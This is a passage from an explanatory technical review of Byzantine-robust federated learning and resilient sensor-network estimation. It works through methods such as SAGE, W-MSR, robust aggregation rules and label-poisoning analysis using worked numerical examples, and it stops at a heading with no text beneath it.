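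The lower bound does not apply, because the clean data serve as a reference, like the portable instrument in the humidity network. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier methods overcame differences between nodes when the server held the entire training dataset, but federated learning is largely meant for cases where the server does not hold that data.

A small clean dataset helps only if it represents the honest nodes' data. If all the clean pictures came from offices, the server would discount updates from warehouse cameras in every round. Even a perfect reference can exclude an honest node with unusual data. The honest average of the ten cameras is 0.6, so the warehouse camera's −3 has the opposite sign and scores zero. Warehouse pictures would then influence the model only through the server's own examples. For a sensor network, collecting clean data may mean taking a calibrated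 instrument to each kind of site and returning when conditions change.

### Sharing only part of the model

The lower bound also assumes that all nodes need the same model. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, dropped this requirement in September 2026. They split each model into a shared representation, which turns raw inputs into useful features, and a personal output layer, which turns the features into a prediction. In each round:

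1. The server sends the current representation to the nodes.
2. Each node fits its own output layer to a batch of its data.
3. The node uses a second batch to compute the gradient for the representation, and adds it to its local momentum.
4. The server combines the momentum vectors with a robust rule and updates the representation.

For example, suppose the error in an air-quality reading is h × (humidity + b × temperature). The sensitivity h is 8 for half of the sensors and 12 for the rest, but b is 0.5 for all of them. Humidity and temperature vary independently around zero, each with an average square of 1. If the sensors had to share a single h, they would disagree permanently. With a personal h, they disagree only while b is wrong:

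| Current value of b | Gradient for b where h should be 8 | Gradient for b where h should be 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As b approaches its correct value, the honest gradients become more alike, so an attacker has a harder time disguising a malicious update as normal variation. In the earlier notation, the variance among honest updates falls towards zero instead of towards a fixed G².

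Toso and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient for the representation that has no permanent term due to differences between the nodes' models. Two parts of the bound shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The rest comes from measurement noise and shrinks as τ, the number of samples per node, increases. One noise term is proportional to κσ² × d/τ, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the size of the output layer. For an output layer of ten numbers, d/τ is 0.1 with 100 samples per node and 0.01 with 1,000. Adding rounds or nodes would not reduce this factor.

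This result depends on every honest node's data fitting the shared representation and some linear output layer, apart from noise. If temperature affected half of the sensors differently, b would differ between nodes and a permanent disagreement would return. The theorem also assumes new data in every round, an exactly fitted output layer, and honest nodes varied enough to determine the whole representation. Each node needs its own labelled data, which a newly installed camera may lack.

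The two-network argument can still apply to the shared part. Suppose humidity and temperature have no effect on ten of 20 sensors, so their h is 0. Five others behave as if b were 0, and the last five as if b were 1. If either group of five may be compromised, the server cannot tell which value of b is right, even though the honest sensors fit the shared model perfectly in both cases. The theorem can hold only because it also requires κ to be below a threshold, which limits the share of compromised nodes.

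## Sensor networks without a trusted centre

In the systems described so far, a server or fusion centre collects every report and applies one rule to all of them. The fire-detection cameras also work this way, although they take turns in that role. Some networks have no such node. A battery-powered sensor may reach only the devices within its radio range, so each node keeps its own estimate, sends it to its neighbours, and adjusts it using the estimates it receives.

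In the simplest scheme without a fusion centre, every node repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its neighbours' estimates, until all of them agree. One compromised node can control the result. Suppose a thermometer sends 30 °C in every round and never adjusts. If the network is connected, every other estimate eventually reaches 30 °C, however many honest nodes there are. If a fusion centre instead averaged one reading of 30 °C with 99 readings of 20 °C, the false reading would raise the average by only 0.1 °C.

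The right defence depends on how the false value enters the network. A node may follow the protocol but use false measurements, as when someone holds a cigarette lighter under a thermostat. This is much easier to withstand than a node that sends false estimates, perhaps different ones to different neighbours.

### When only the measurements are false

Chen, Kar and Moura (2018), in *Resilient Distributed Parameter Estimation with Heterogeneous Data*, designed the Saturating Adaptive Gain Estimator (SAGE) for false measurements. The nodes estimate a list of fixed numbers, θ, such as the concentration of a pollutant at every location in a city. Node n's readings at time t are

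yₙ(t) = Hₙθ + noise + aₙ(t).

The node knows the matrix Hₙ, which has one row for each of its readings. If the node measures only the third location, Hₙ is a single row with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. The term aₙ(t) is the attack, which can take any value. A stream is the series of values that one reading takes over time, and an attacker may compromise only some of a node's streams.

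In each round, every node does the following:

1. Send its current estimate of the whole list, xₙ, to its neighbours.
2. Add the latest readings to a running average of each stream, ȳₙ.
3. Compare each averaged reading with the value that xₙ predicts for it. The difference is called the innovation. If it is larger than a threshold γₜ, shorten it to γₜ.
4. Move xₙ towards the neighbours' estimates, and also in the direction of the shortened innovations.

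As a formula, the new estimate is

xₙ − βₜ × (sum of xₙ − xₗ over the neighbours l) + αₜHₙᵀKₙ(ȳₙ − Hₙxₙ),

where Kₙ multiplies each innovation by the smaller of 1 and γₜ/|innovation|.

Suppose a node estimates a single temperature at 20 °C, its two neighbours send 22 and 24, and its own thermometer has averaged 35. With βₜ = 0.1, the neighbours' values raise the estimate by 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6. The innovation is 15, but γₜ = 5 limits it to 5, so with αₜ = 0.2 it adds only 0.2 × 5 = 1. The new estimate is 21.6 °C.

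This resembles centred clipping, with the node's own estimate as the reference, except that the threshold shrinks over time. Suppose ten nodes measure the same temperature and three of their streams are compromised. While the shared estimate is more than γₜ too high, each honest stream pulls it down by γₜ and each compromised stream pushes it up by at most γₜ, so the honest total of 7γₜ outweighs the compromised total of at most 3γₜ. Once the error e is smaller than γₜ, the honest streams pull with a total of 7e, and the error settles at 3γₜ/7 or less, which shrinks towards zero as γₜ does.

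If the threshold shrinks too fast, the nodes will ignore honest readings too. Chen, Kar and Moura make it shrink more slowly than the noise in the running averages, so that honest innovations eventually fall below it. In their simulations, the threshold γₜ was proportional to 1/t^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Their theorem cannot guarantee that the error shrinks faster than this, whereas the error of an ordinary average halves with four times as many readings.

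### Why the layout of the network does not matter

Under this threat, even nodes with false readings send truthful messages to each other. Only the innovations disturb agreement, and each stream can add at most αₜγₜ per round. This bound shrinks faster than βₜ, which sets how strongly neighbours pull each other together. The nodes therefore always end up agreeing, even if every stream is compromised, though in that case they agree on a wrong value.

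Once the nodes agree, their common estimate depends on all the streams, much as it would at a fusion centre. The network's layout affects how long the nodes take to agree, but not how many compromised streams they can tolerate.

The network only has to be connected on average. If four nodes are linked in a line and only one randomly chosen link works in each round, the network is not connected in any single round, but information still travels from one end to the other over time. The proof assumes that which links work in each round is independent of earlier rounds, so it does not cover an attacker who permanently jams a particular link.

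SAGE also assumes that θ stays fixed, but real air pollution changes. Because the nodes average all past readings, a stream counts as compromised if the attacker has ever altered it. An earlier algorithm in *Resilient Distributed Estimation* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2017) tolerated an attacker who could switch sensors every round, as long as fewer than half were under attack at any time. But it required noiseless sensors that all measured the same thing.

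### How many sensors must see each location

Suppose three air-quality sensors measure the market square, two measure the harbour, and one of the five may be compromised. If the market sensors report 40, 41 and 90 micrograms per cubic metre, the two that agree outnumber the third. If the harbour sensors report 25 and 60, no algorithm can identify the false reading from the data alone, even at a fusion centre that receives all five readings.

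This overlap between sensors is called redundancy. To withstand any s compromised streams, the network must still determine θ after losing any 2s streams. With s = 1, losing two sensors would leave the market with one and the harbour with none. The factor is two because the attacker can falsify s streams to match a different θ, and the centre then needs more than s honest streams to rule that θ out.

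SAGE's guarantee uses a related condition. Let h be the row of H for a given stream, scaled to length 1, and let 𝒢 be the sum of hhᵀ over the uncompromised streams. The guarantee holds if

smallest eigenvalue of 𝒢 > number of compromised streams.

The eigenvalue measures how much information the honest streams provide about whatever they measure least well. If every stream measures a single location, the eigenvalue equals the number of honest streams at the location with the fewest. In that case, SAGE can withstand as many compromised streams as any fusion centre could.

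When streams measure mixtures of the unknowns, SAGE may need more sensors than a centre. Suppose each sensor measures a target's position along one compass direction, without noise. With sensors for north, north-east, east and south-east, a centre can withstand one false reading, because the three honest readings fit a single point and no other three do. But the smallest eigenvalue for three of these sensors is exactly 1, which is not greater than the one compromised stream. Five evenly spaced directions would raise it to 1.5 and satisfy the condition. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so SAGE may still work with four.)

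Chen, Kar and Moura simulated 100 robots mapping a grid of 10,000 squares, with each robot seeing only the squares around it. Ten compromised robots reported the highest possible safety score for every square they saw, which made 16,082 of the 93,025 data streams false. SAGE's error kept falling, while the same method without the threshold had a permanent error.

The guarantee covers only four compromised streams if the attacker can choose which ones. The network withstood thousands of compromised streams because each stream affects the estimate for only one square. About nine robots saw each square on average, so an attacker would need about five of those nine to falsify the square's estimate.

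In a second simulation, 500 nodes located a target, with 100 of them reporting false positions. Each link failed in 10% of rounds. SAGE's error fell over time here too, but at one noise level, the fitted error after 1,000 rounds was 2.4 times as high with 100 compromised nodes as with none. The paper gives the limit for this network as 250 compromised streams, but its strict inequality allows only 249. The best starting value for the threshold depended on the target's position and on the attack, neither of which an operator would know in advance.

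### Different measurements and different data

When Chen, Kar and Moura call their sensors heterogeneous, they mean that the sensors measure different entries of the same list. A reading of 25 at the harbour therefore does not conflict with a reading of 40 at the market, and the matrices Hₙ record which readings should match. The heterogeneous data in the earlier sections were different. The warehouse camera's data favoured a different model from the office cameras' data, and no such matrix explained why its updates differed from theirs.

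SAGE assumes that the same θ fits every honest stream apart from noise, so G is zero in the earlier notation. B can still be large, since most sensors provide no information about most locations. The limit is the same as in the humidity network, where robust training failed once there were as many compromised nodes as informative honest nodes.

If Hₙ misdescribes what a sensor measures, an honest sensor can use up the network's tolerance for compromised streams. Suppose one of the three market sensors hangs beside a bus stop and correctly reads 70. If Hₙ describes it as measuring the whole square, it counts as a compromised stream, and an attacker needs to compromise only one more to exceed the tolerance.

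### When a node sends false estimates

SAGE limits a node's own readings but accepts its neighbours' estimates in full, so it offers no protection against the thermometer that always sends 30 °C. The standard defence against false messages is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. It applies the trimming used at a fusion centre separately at each node:

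1. Collect the neighbours' values.
2. Of the values higher than the node's own, drop the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. Do the same with the f lowest of the values below its own.
4. Average the remaining values and the node's own, using any positive weights.

Suppose f = 1, and a node whose own value is 20 °C receives 19, 21, 22 and 90 °C. It drops 19 and 90, then averages 20, 21 and 22 to get 21 °C.

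Here f is the maximum number of compromised nodes among any honest node's neighbours, not in the whole network. A false value can therefore remain after trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest values. If it were higher than all of them, it would remain only if f even higher values were trimmed first. Those would also have to be false, so the neighbourhood would contain f + 1 false values, which exceeds the limit. The honest nodes' values therefore always stay within the range of their starting values.

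The guarantee allows the sensors to agree on any value in that range. For thermometers in one room, any value between 19 and 22 °C may be good enough, but for pollution sensors that start with readings of 5 in a park and 80 beside a motorway, agreeing on a value in between would be useless.

### Why trimming needs a densely linked network

Trimming can also stop honest nodes from agreeing. Suppose eight honest thermometers form two groups of four. Each node is linked to the other three in its group and to one partner in the other group. One group starts at 20 °C and the other at 24 °C. With f = 1, each node in the cooler group receives 20, 20, 20 and 24, and drops 24. Each node in the warmer group likewise drops 20, so both groups keep their starting values and never agree.

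An attacker would have to remove four nodes to split the network. That would be more than enough connectivity to overcome one compromised node if every node knew the whole layout. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) used networks of this kind to show that local trimming needs a stronger property, called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of nodes with no members in common, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its group. In the example, each node has one neighbour outside its group of four, so the network is only 1-robust.

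*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR works if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. Suppose a group of honest nodes all hold the lowest value, and one of them has 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most f of these neighbours are compromised, so at least f + 1 are honest and hold higher values. The node drops at most f values above its own, so at least one higher honest value remains and raises the node's value. This can fail with 2f-robustness, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that for every f there is a 2f-robust network that never reaches agreement.

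If at most f nodes in the whole network are compromised, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, the exact requirement is a variant called (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness, according to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017). For any two groups with no nodes in common, either every node in one group must have at least f + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least f + 1 nodes across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. Identical messages are a plausible assumption for radio broadcasts, because all neighbours in range hear the same signal.

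Checking these conditions directly means comparing every pair of groups of nodes. Eight nodes form 3,025 such pairs, and 50 nodes form more than 10²³. Building a network with known robustness is easier, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives designs that reach maximum robustness with as few links as possible.

Unreliable links are also harder to handle with W-MSR than with SAGE. A version of W-MSR described in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) lets nodes use values from the last few rounds, so the network can be sparse at any one moment. But the links that worked at some point in those rounds must together form a (2f + 1)-robust network, whereas SAGE only requires them to connect the nodes.

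### Combining trimming with new measurements

W-MSR makes nodes agree, but it takes in no measurements after the start. Yan, Li and Ishii (2023) added them in *Resilient Distributed Parameter Estimation in Sensor Networks*. Each honest node trims its neighbours' estimates entry by entry, averages the rest with its own, and corrects the result using its own measurements.

The correction relies on separating the unknowns algebraically. Suppose θ = (2.5, −1), and a sensor first measures θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0.5 and then 2θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 2. Neither reading alone determines θ, but together they give θ₁ = 2.5 and θ₂ = −1, so the sensor can correct each entry separately. With Yan and colleagues' settings for this sensor, each correction removes about 71% of the error left after averaging.

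A sensor whose readings always measure the same combination of θ's components cannot determine θ from its own data and has to learn from its neighbours. The guarantee therefore requires a set S of sensors that can each determine θ alone. Every group of sensors outside S must contain at least one sensor with 3f + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. For f = 1, S must therefore have at least four sensors, and every other sensor must have at least four neighbours.

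Yan and colleagues tested eight sensors, four of them in S. One compromised sensor always sent (2, −2), and the other sent a vector whose first entry kept growing. No honest sensor had both as neighbours, so f = 1 was enough, and all six honest sensors converged to the true values. But the simulation had no measurement noise, so the three honest sensors in S could have found θ exactly from a few of their own readings. The test therefore shows that correct values can spread to the other three sensors despite the attack, but not that the sensors can average away noise under attack, which Yan and colleagues leave to future work.

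For the air-quality network, the nodes could run this method separately for each location. The guarantee would then require at least four sensors at every location to withstand one node that sends false estimates, whereas SAGE requires three to withstand one false measurement. The method would also require many more links.

### Sharing less with neighbours

*Distributed Filtering Design with Enhanced Resilience to Coordinated Byzantine Attacks* (Moradi, Gogineni and colleagues, 2023) studies nodes that track a moving target. Each node runs a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's next state and corrects the prediction using new measurements and the neighbours' estimates. To limit the damage from false estimates, each node sends only some entries of its estimate each round, in rotation, and the receivers fill in the rest from their own estimates.

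If nodes share a quarter of the entries, false data enter a quarter as often, and the attack term in the squared-error formula shrinks to a quarter. Sharing fewer entries also saves energy and needs no trimming. In a simulation with 25 nodes, it reduced the error when an attacker controlled the five nodes with the most links, and increased it only slightly when there was no attack.

The slowdown was probably small because of the simulation's design. Every node's measurements covered all eight entries of the target's state, so a node could have tracked the target alone. Partial sharing weakens the influence of honest neighbours as much as that of compromised ones. If each node measured only one location, it would depend on its neighbours for everything else, and sharing less would slow it down much more.

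The attack was also weaker than those in the earlier sections, because the compromised nodes added zero-mean random noise of limited strength. Partial sharing would also make a constant shift enter less often, but the honest estimates that could correct it would arrive less often as well. Moradi and colleagues also found that the attackers could raise the error by choosing which entries to send first, and that this worked best when nodes shared only a small part of their estimates.

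### Where compromised nodes do the most harm

Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* that, without a fusion centre, the share of compromised nodes varies from one neighbourhood to the next. It therefore matters which of several identical nodes an attacker captures, whereas with a fusion centre it makes no difference. Suppose five of 50 nodes are compromised at random and each node has four neighbours. On average, about two of the 45 honest nodes will have at least two compromised neighbours, so a rule designed to tolerate only one (f = 1) would fail at those nodes.

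An attacker who knows the network's layout can choose which nodes to compromise more effectively than by picking at random. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, September 2026) proposes a score for how strongly a set of compromised nodes influences the rest. As nodes average their neighbours' models, the score adds up the weight that reaches honest nodes from compromised ones over all rounds, directly or through other nodes. In a line of five nodes that give each neighbour a weight of one-third, a single compromised node scores 0.33 in the middle and 0.19 at the end after two rounds.

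The experiments used 50 nodes, five of them compromised, to train models on handwritten digits, with plain averaging and similar data at every node. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost.

| Network | Random placement | Nodes with most links | Placement by influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| Ten tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
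| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Dense core and sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

The network in the last row most closely resembles a field of sensors with short-range radios. In that network, capturing the nodes with the most links was no more effective than capturing nodes at random, probably because the best-connected nodes tend to be close together and influence the same neighbours. An operator who protected only the best-connected sensors would therefore leave the more damaging positions unprotected.

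Placement mattered even more when honest nodes used BALANCE, a robust rule under which a node ignores models too far from its own. With four of 20 nodes compromised, Gabrielli and Tolomei first used the positions from BALANCE's original evaluation. A backdoor attack then succeeded on 39% of test images in a random network and 16% in a ring. Moving the four compromised nodes to the most influential positions raised these figures to 99.8% and 82%. Published test results for a decentralised defence may therefore depend as much on where the researchers put the attackers as on the defence.

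### Vehicles that share what they see

Connected cars can exchange sensor data so that one car learns about a pedestrian hidden from it behind a truck. Each car processes its camera or lidar data with a neural network and sends an intermediate result, called a feature map. The receiving car merges the maps with its own and decodes them into a list of objects. *CP-Guard+* (2025) describes how a compromised car can alter its map so that the receiver detects objects that do not exist.

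Most defences use the receiving car's own view as the reference, much as FLTrust uses the server's clean data. ROBOSAC picks a random subset of the other cars and checks whether the objects detected using their data match the car's own detections. It measures the match by dividing the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 4 by 2 metres, offset lengthwise by one metre, overlap on 6 of the 10 square metres they cover, which gives 0.6.

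If the check fails, the car tries another subset. With two compromised cars among six, a random subset of three contains only honest cars one time in five, so the car needs about five tries on average. ROBOSAC needs an estimate of how many cars are compromised to set the subset size and the number of tries. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises this requirement, since a car usually has no such estimate, and proposes a defence that does not need one.

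A car's own view is a poor check on reports of objects hidden from it, which are the objects that make sharing useful. The car sees an empty street, so a report of a pedestrian behind the truck conflicts with its view whether the pedestrian is real or invented. The car can check another car's reports where their views overlap, but a compromised car could report accurately there and add a false object only in the hidden area. Checking the hidden area takes redundancy, as at the harbour and the market, because three other cars would have to see that area to outvote one false report.

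An attacker may also compromise the car's own sensors, for example by feeding false signals to its lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) therefore does not assume that the receiving car is trustworthy, and proposes a statistical method for finding the compromised cars. Without a trusted view, the limit of one half applies again, unless the car has other evidence, such as a roadside camera.

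## What filtering costs honest nodes

Rules that discard unusual reports or give them less weight sometimes treat honest reports this way. The model may then be less accurate even when no node is compromised, and the drop in accuracy may mostly affect nodes with unusual data.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of common aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 nodes that held different data. The table shows some of the results without an attack. Norm bounding shortens any update longer than a fixed limit.

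| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

The trimmed mean may have cost nothing because it trims only as many values as there are compromised nodes in the round. In the earlier test with 16 nodes and very different data, trimming seven values from each end cost 22 percentage points. (The fire-detection defences also scored two to three points below plain averaging without an attack, though most of that gap probably had another cause.)

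Overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a few nodes. Suppose a shared model is right on 95% of pictures from nine office cameras and 85% from one warehouse camera, for an overall accuracy of 94%. If a filter excludes the warehouse camera and accuracy there falls to 45%, overall accuracy falls only to 90%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list the assumptions behind 17 defences, ten of which require honest nodes to have identically distributed data. They add that researchers have mostly studied nodes with different amounts of data or different shares of each class, and have paid less attention to nodes whose data for the same class look different. Sensors built from different hardware often differ in this way.

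### Radio sensors of three types

ElectroSense is a network of cheap sensors, run by members of the public, that monitors radio spectrum use. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect sensors whose software an attacker has altered to send false spectrum data. The models take as input counts of 75 kinds of internal event on the sensor's computer, such as memory use and file access, over 50-second windows, rather than the spectrum data.

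The researchers used four physical sensors: a Raspberry Pi 3, two Raspberry Pi 4s with 2 GB of memory, and a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB. They ran two versions of the normal software for five days each and eight kinds of altered software for four hours each. They divided the data from three of the sensors among 12 simulated nodes, four for each type of device, and kept the remaining sensor for testing.

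They trained two kinds of model:

- The anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour. It compresses each set of measurements, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.
- The classifier learns from examples labelled "normal" or "attack". In each group of four nodes, one held only normal data, and the other three each held normal data and examples of one attack.

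When all nodes were honest, both models recognised six of the eight attacks at least 93% of the time and almost always missed the other two. A further test showed what happens when a model learns nothing from one type of device. An anomaly detector trained only on Raspberry Pi 4s raised an alarm on every sample of normal behaviour from the Raspberry Pi 3. A classifier trained the same way missed almost every attack on the Raspberry Pi 3. (The paper's text describes the opposite error for the classifier, but its table shows this one.)

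The researchers then let up to a third of the nodes attack the training itself. Some trained on false data, and others sent random weights. In a third attack, called model cancelling, malicious nodes sent the last shared model multiplied by a negative number that brings the average to zero. With 12 honest nodes, a single malicious node has to multiply the model by −12, while six need only −2 each.

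The table compares plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, and trimmed means that drop one or two values at each end. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the model detects.

| Attack on the training | Anomaly detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False data | One malicious node cut plain averaging below 70%. The median did best. | Plain averaging lost little. The trimmed mean did best, and the median did poorly. |
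| Model cancelling | Plain averaging withstood one malicious node, and the median withstood six. | Even dropping two values at each end, the trimmed mean fell below 20% with three malicious nodes. The median did better from four upwards, but still poorly. |
| Random weights | The median did best. | Dropping two values at each end did best. The median did poorly with few malicious nodes and well with four or more. |

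In the anomaly detector, the median lost a lot of accuracy only when nodes of one Raspberry Pi 4 type trained on false data. In the classifier, the median did worst on the Raspberry Pi 3. Under false labels, its score sometimes rose when more nodes became malicious. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest, in discussing model cancelling, that the median may discard the good weights from the Raspberry Pi 3 nodes because those nodes are a minority.

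For example, suppose the eight Raspberry Pi 4 nodes send 1 for some weight and the four Raspberry Pi 3 nodes send −1. The average is 0.33. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging gives 0.4, and dropping the two highest and two lowest gives 0.5. The median is 1, so the Raspberry Pi 3 nodes have no influence on this weight, like the outdoor cameras in the bucketing example.

The study did not test this explanation, and the way the classifier's data were divided among nodes suggests another. Only three of the 12 nodes, one of each device type, had examples of any given attack. If recognising that attack requires changing a weight, the median for that weight may follow the other nine nodes instead of the three with examples. The median could therefore discard information about attacks as well as about the Raspberry Pi 3. In the anomaly detector, every honest node had the same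 task, and two of the three device types behaved alike.

The server could apply the rule separately to each type of device so that other nodes don't outvote the Raspberry Pi 3 nodes. But 12 nodes together can tolerate up to five compromised ones, while a group of four can tolerate only one.

The experiment was also small. All four nodes of each type used data from the same physical sensor, so they were probably more alike than nodes with separate sensors would be. There was only one Raspberry Pi 3, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the quirks of that device.

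### When plain averaging is enough

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) later gave a theoretical explanation for the classifier's resistance to false labels under plain averaging. They consider compromised nodes that have some wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol exactly, so they cannot send arbitrary vectors.

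ξ is the greatest distance between any honest node's gradient and the honest average, over all models, and A is the greatest distance between any mislabelling node's gradient and that average. The central assumption, bounded disturbance, is that A is finite.

If f of n nodes have wrong labels, the plain average differs from the honest average by f/n times the distance between the two groups' averages. This difference is at most (f/n)A. Peng and colleagues prove that, after long training, the squared gradient of the honest loss is at most of order (f/n)²A². They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)² × min(A², ξ²) unless it is given the identities of the compromised nodes.

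When A is at most about ξ, the two expressions match, so plain averaging is order-optimal, meaning no other method can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor. This holds for any fraction of mislabelling nodes, although the error grows with that fraction.

For example, suppose one of ten nodes has wrong labels and A = ξ = 1. The squared error of the plain average is at most 0.01 in any round. The trimmed mean has a robustness coefficient of 1/8, so its squared error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.125. Filtering can add more error than it removes because the rule may discard honest values as far out as the false ones.

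The earlier lower bound, of order (f/n)G², agrees with (f/n)²ξ² even though it looks larger, because G² is an average and ξ is a maximum. In the worst-case networks for the earlier bound, only about f honest nodes lie at distance ξ, so G² is about (f/n)ξ².

### Where bounded disturbance fails

Peng and colleagues prove that A is finite for softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability. For each picture, the gradient for a class is the pixel values times a multiplier, which is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the picture has that label. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The multiplier for that class is −0.1 if the picture is labeled correctly and 0.9 if it isn't. The false label therefore reverses the gradient and makes it nine times as long, but the multiplier always stays between −1 and 1.

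The limit no longer applies if a node makes up its update, as in model cancelling. It also depends on the size of the inputs, so an attacker who can multiply the pixel values by 1,000 can make the gradient about 1,000 times as long. In the ElectroSense anomaly detector, malicious nodes changed the inputs, not just the labels, and one node in 12 was enough to do serious damage under plain averaging.

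False labels can also do unlimited damage when the model predicts a number instead of a class. Take the loss ½(wx − y)² with x = 1 and w = 10. If the true target y is 10, the gradient is zero. A false target of 1,000 gives a gradient of −990, and the gradient's magnitude grows without limit as the false target increases. Many sensing tasks involve predicting a number, such as correcting an air-quality reading for humidity, so the designer would have to limit the range of y.

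Even a finite A may be much larger than ξ. When honest nodes hold similar data, their gradients lie close together, and the mislabelling node stands out. A filter can then remove it with little harm to the honest nodes.

Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 using ten nodes, one of which had wrong labels. They compared the plain average with four defences, including the trimmed mean and centred clipping. When the nodes held similar data, the plain average was clearly less accurate than the defences in softmax regression, but close to attack-free training in the neural networks. When each node held a single class, every method lost accuracy, but the plain average did best. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the mislabelling node had the only pictures of its class.

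Another test on digits varied both how much the nodes differed and the share of wrong labels. When the nodes differed most, the plain average did best at every share, including zero. At zero there was no attack, so the defences lost accuracy only because they weakened honest updates.

For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured A during training and found that it stayed bounded, but they have no proof that it must.

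### How many nodes can an attacker control?

In most of the experiments described so far, attackers controlled between 10% and 45% of the nodes. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such rates are unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to compromise 25% of them.

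One study estimated that buying a device to compromise costs about $25. At that price, 250 million devices would cost over $6 billion, before the cost of keeping the attack hidden and up to date. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords. The study put the practical limit on compromised nodes at 0.1% for attackers who alter only the training data, and at 0.01% for attackers who write their own updates.

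Sampling weakens such an attacker further. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone.

The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging at these rates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of nodes | False updates, 0.01% of nodes |
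|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for false data, but false updates lower accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a commercial system.

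Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of the nodes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and norm bounding protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each node may use also worked well against false data, because more mislabelled data produce longer updates.

Peng and colleagues object that the study lacks a theoretical basis and covers only tiny attack rates, while their own experiments compromised 10% of the nodes. Other researchers have accepted the study's criticism of unrealistic tests. *BadSampler* (2024), which presents an attack that makes a model forget what it has learned, follows all of the study's practical ranges in its experiments. But high attack rates remain common. A November 2026 test of private training compromised 250 of 1,000 nodes.

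Percentages of compromised devices taken from phone networks are a poor guide for small sensor networks. One compromised node is 20% of the five fire-detection cameras and 8% of the 12 ElectroSense nodes. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied networks of up to 100 nodes and found that false data had no effect, even with plain averaging. They dismiss false updates in such networks because the members are banks or hospitals with contracts and professionally maintained software. That reasoning doesn't apply to a radio sensor on a volunteer's balcony, which has neither. The study also excludes backdoors and attackers who register many false identities.

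### Hiding updates from the server

Someone who sees a node's updates can sometimes work out what data produced them. Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server learn only the sum of all nodes' updates. In a common version, each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

In the first example of an attack on federated learning, the three gradients were 1.0, 1.4 and −17.4. After masking, the nodes might send 26.0, −16.6 and −24.4. These still add up to −15.0, so the server can compute the average. But it cannot use them to detect that the third gradient is extreme, sort the real gradients or measure the distances between them.

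A robust rule needs to see each node's individual update. The private version of the geometric median avoids this by using only averages, but it must trust each node to calculate its own weight. Other cryptographic methods can compute a robust rule on encrypted updates, but Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, consider the computation prohibitive.

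### Adding noise for privacy

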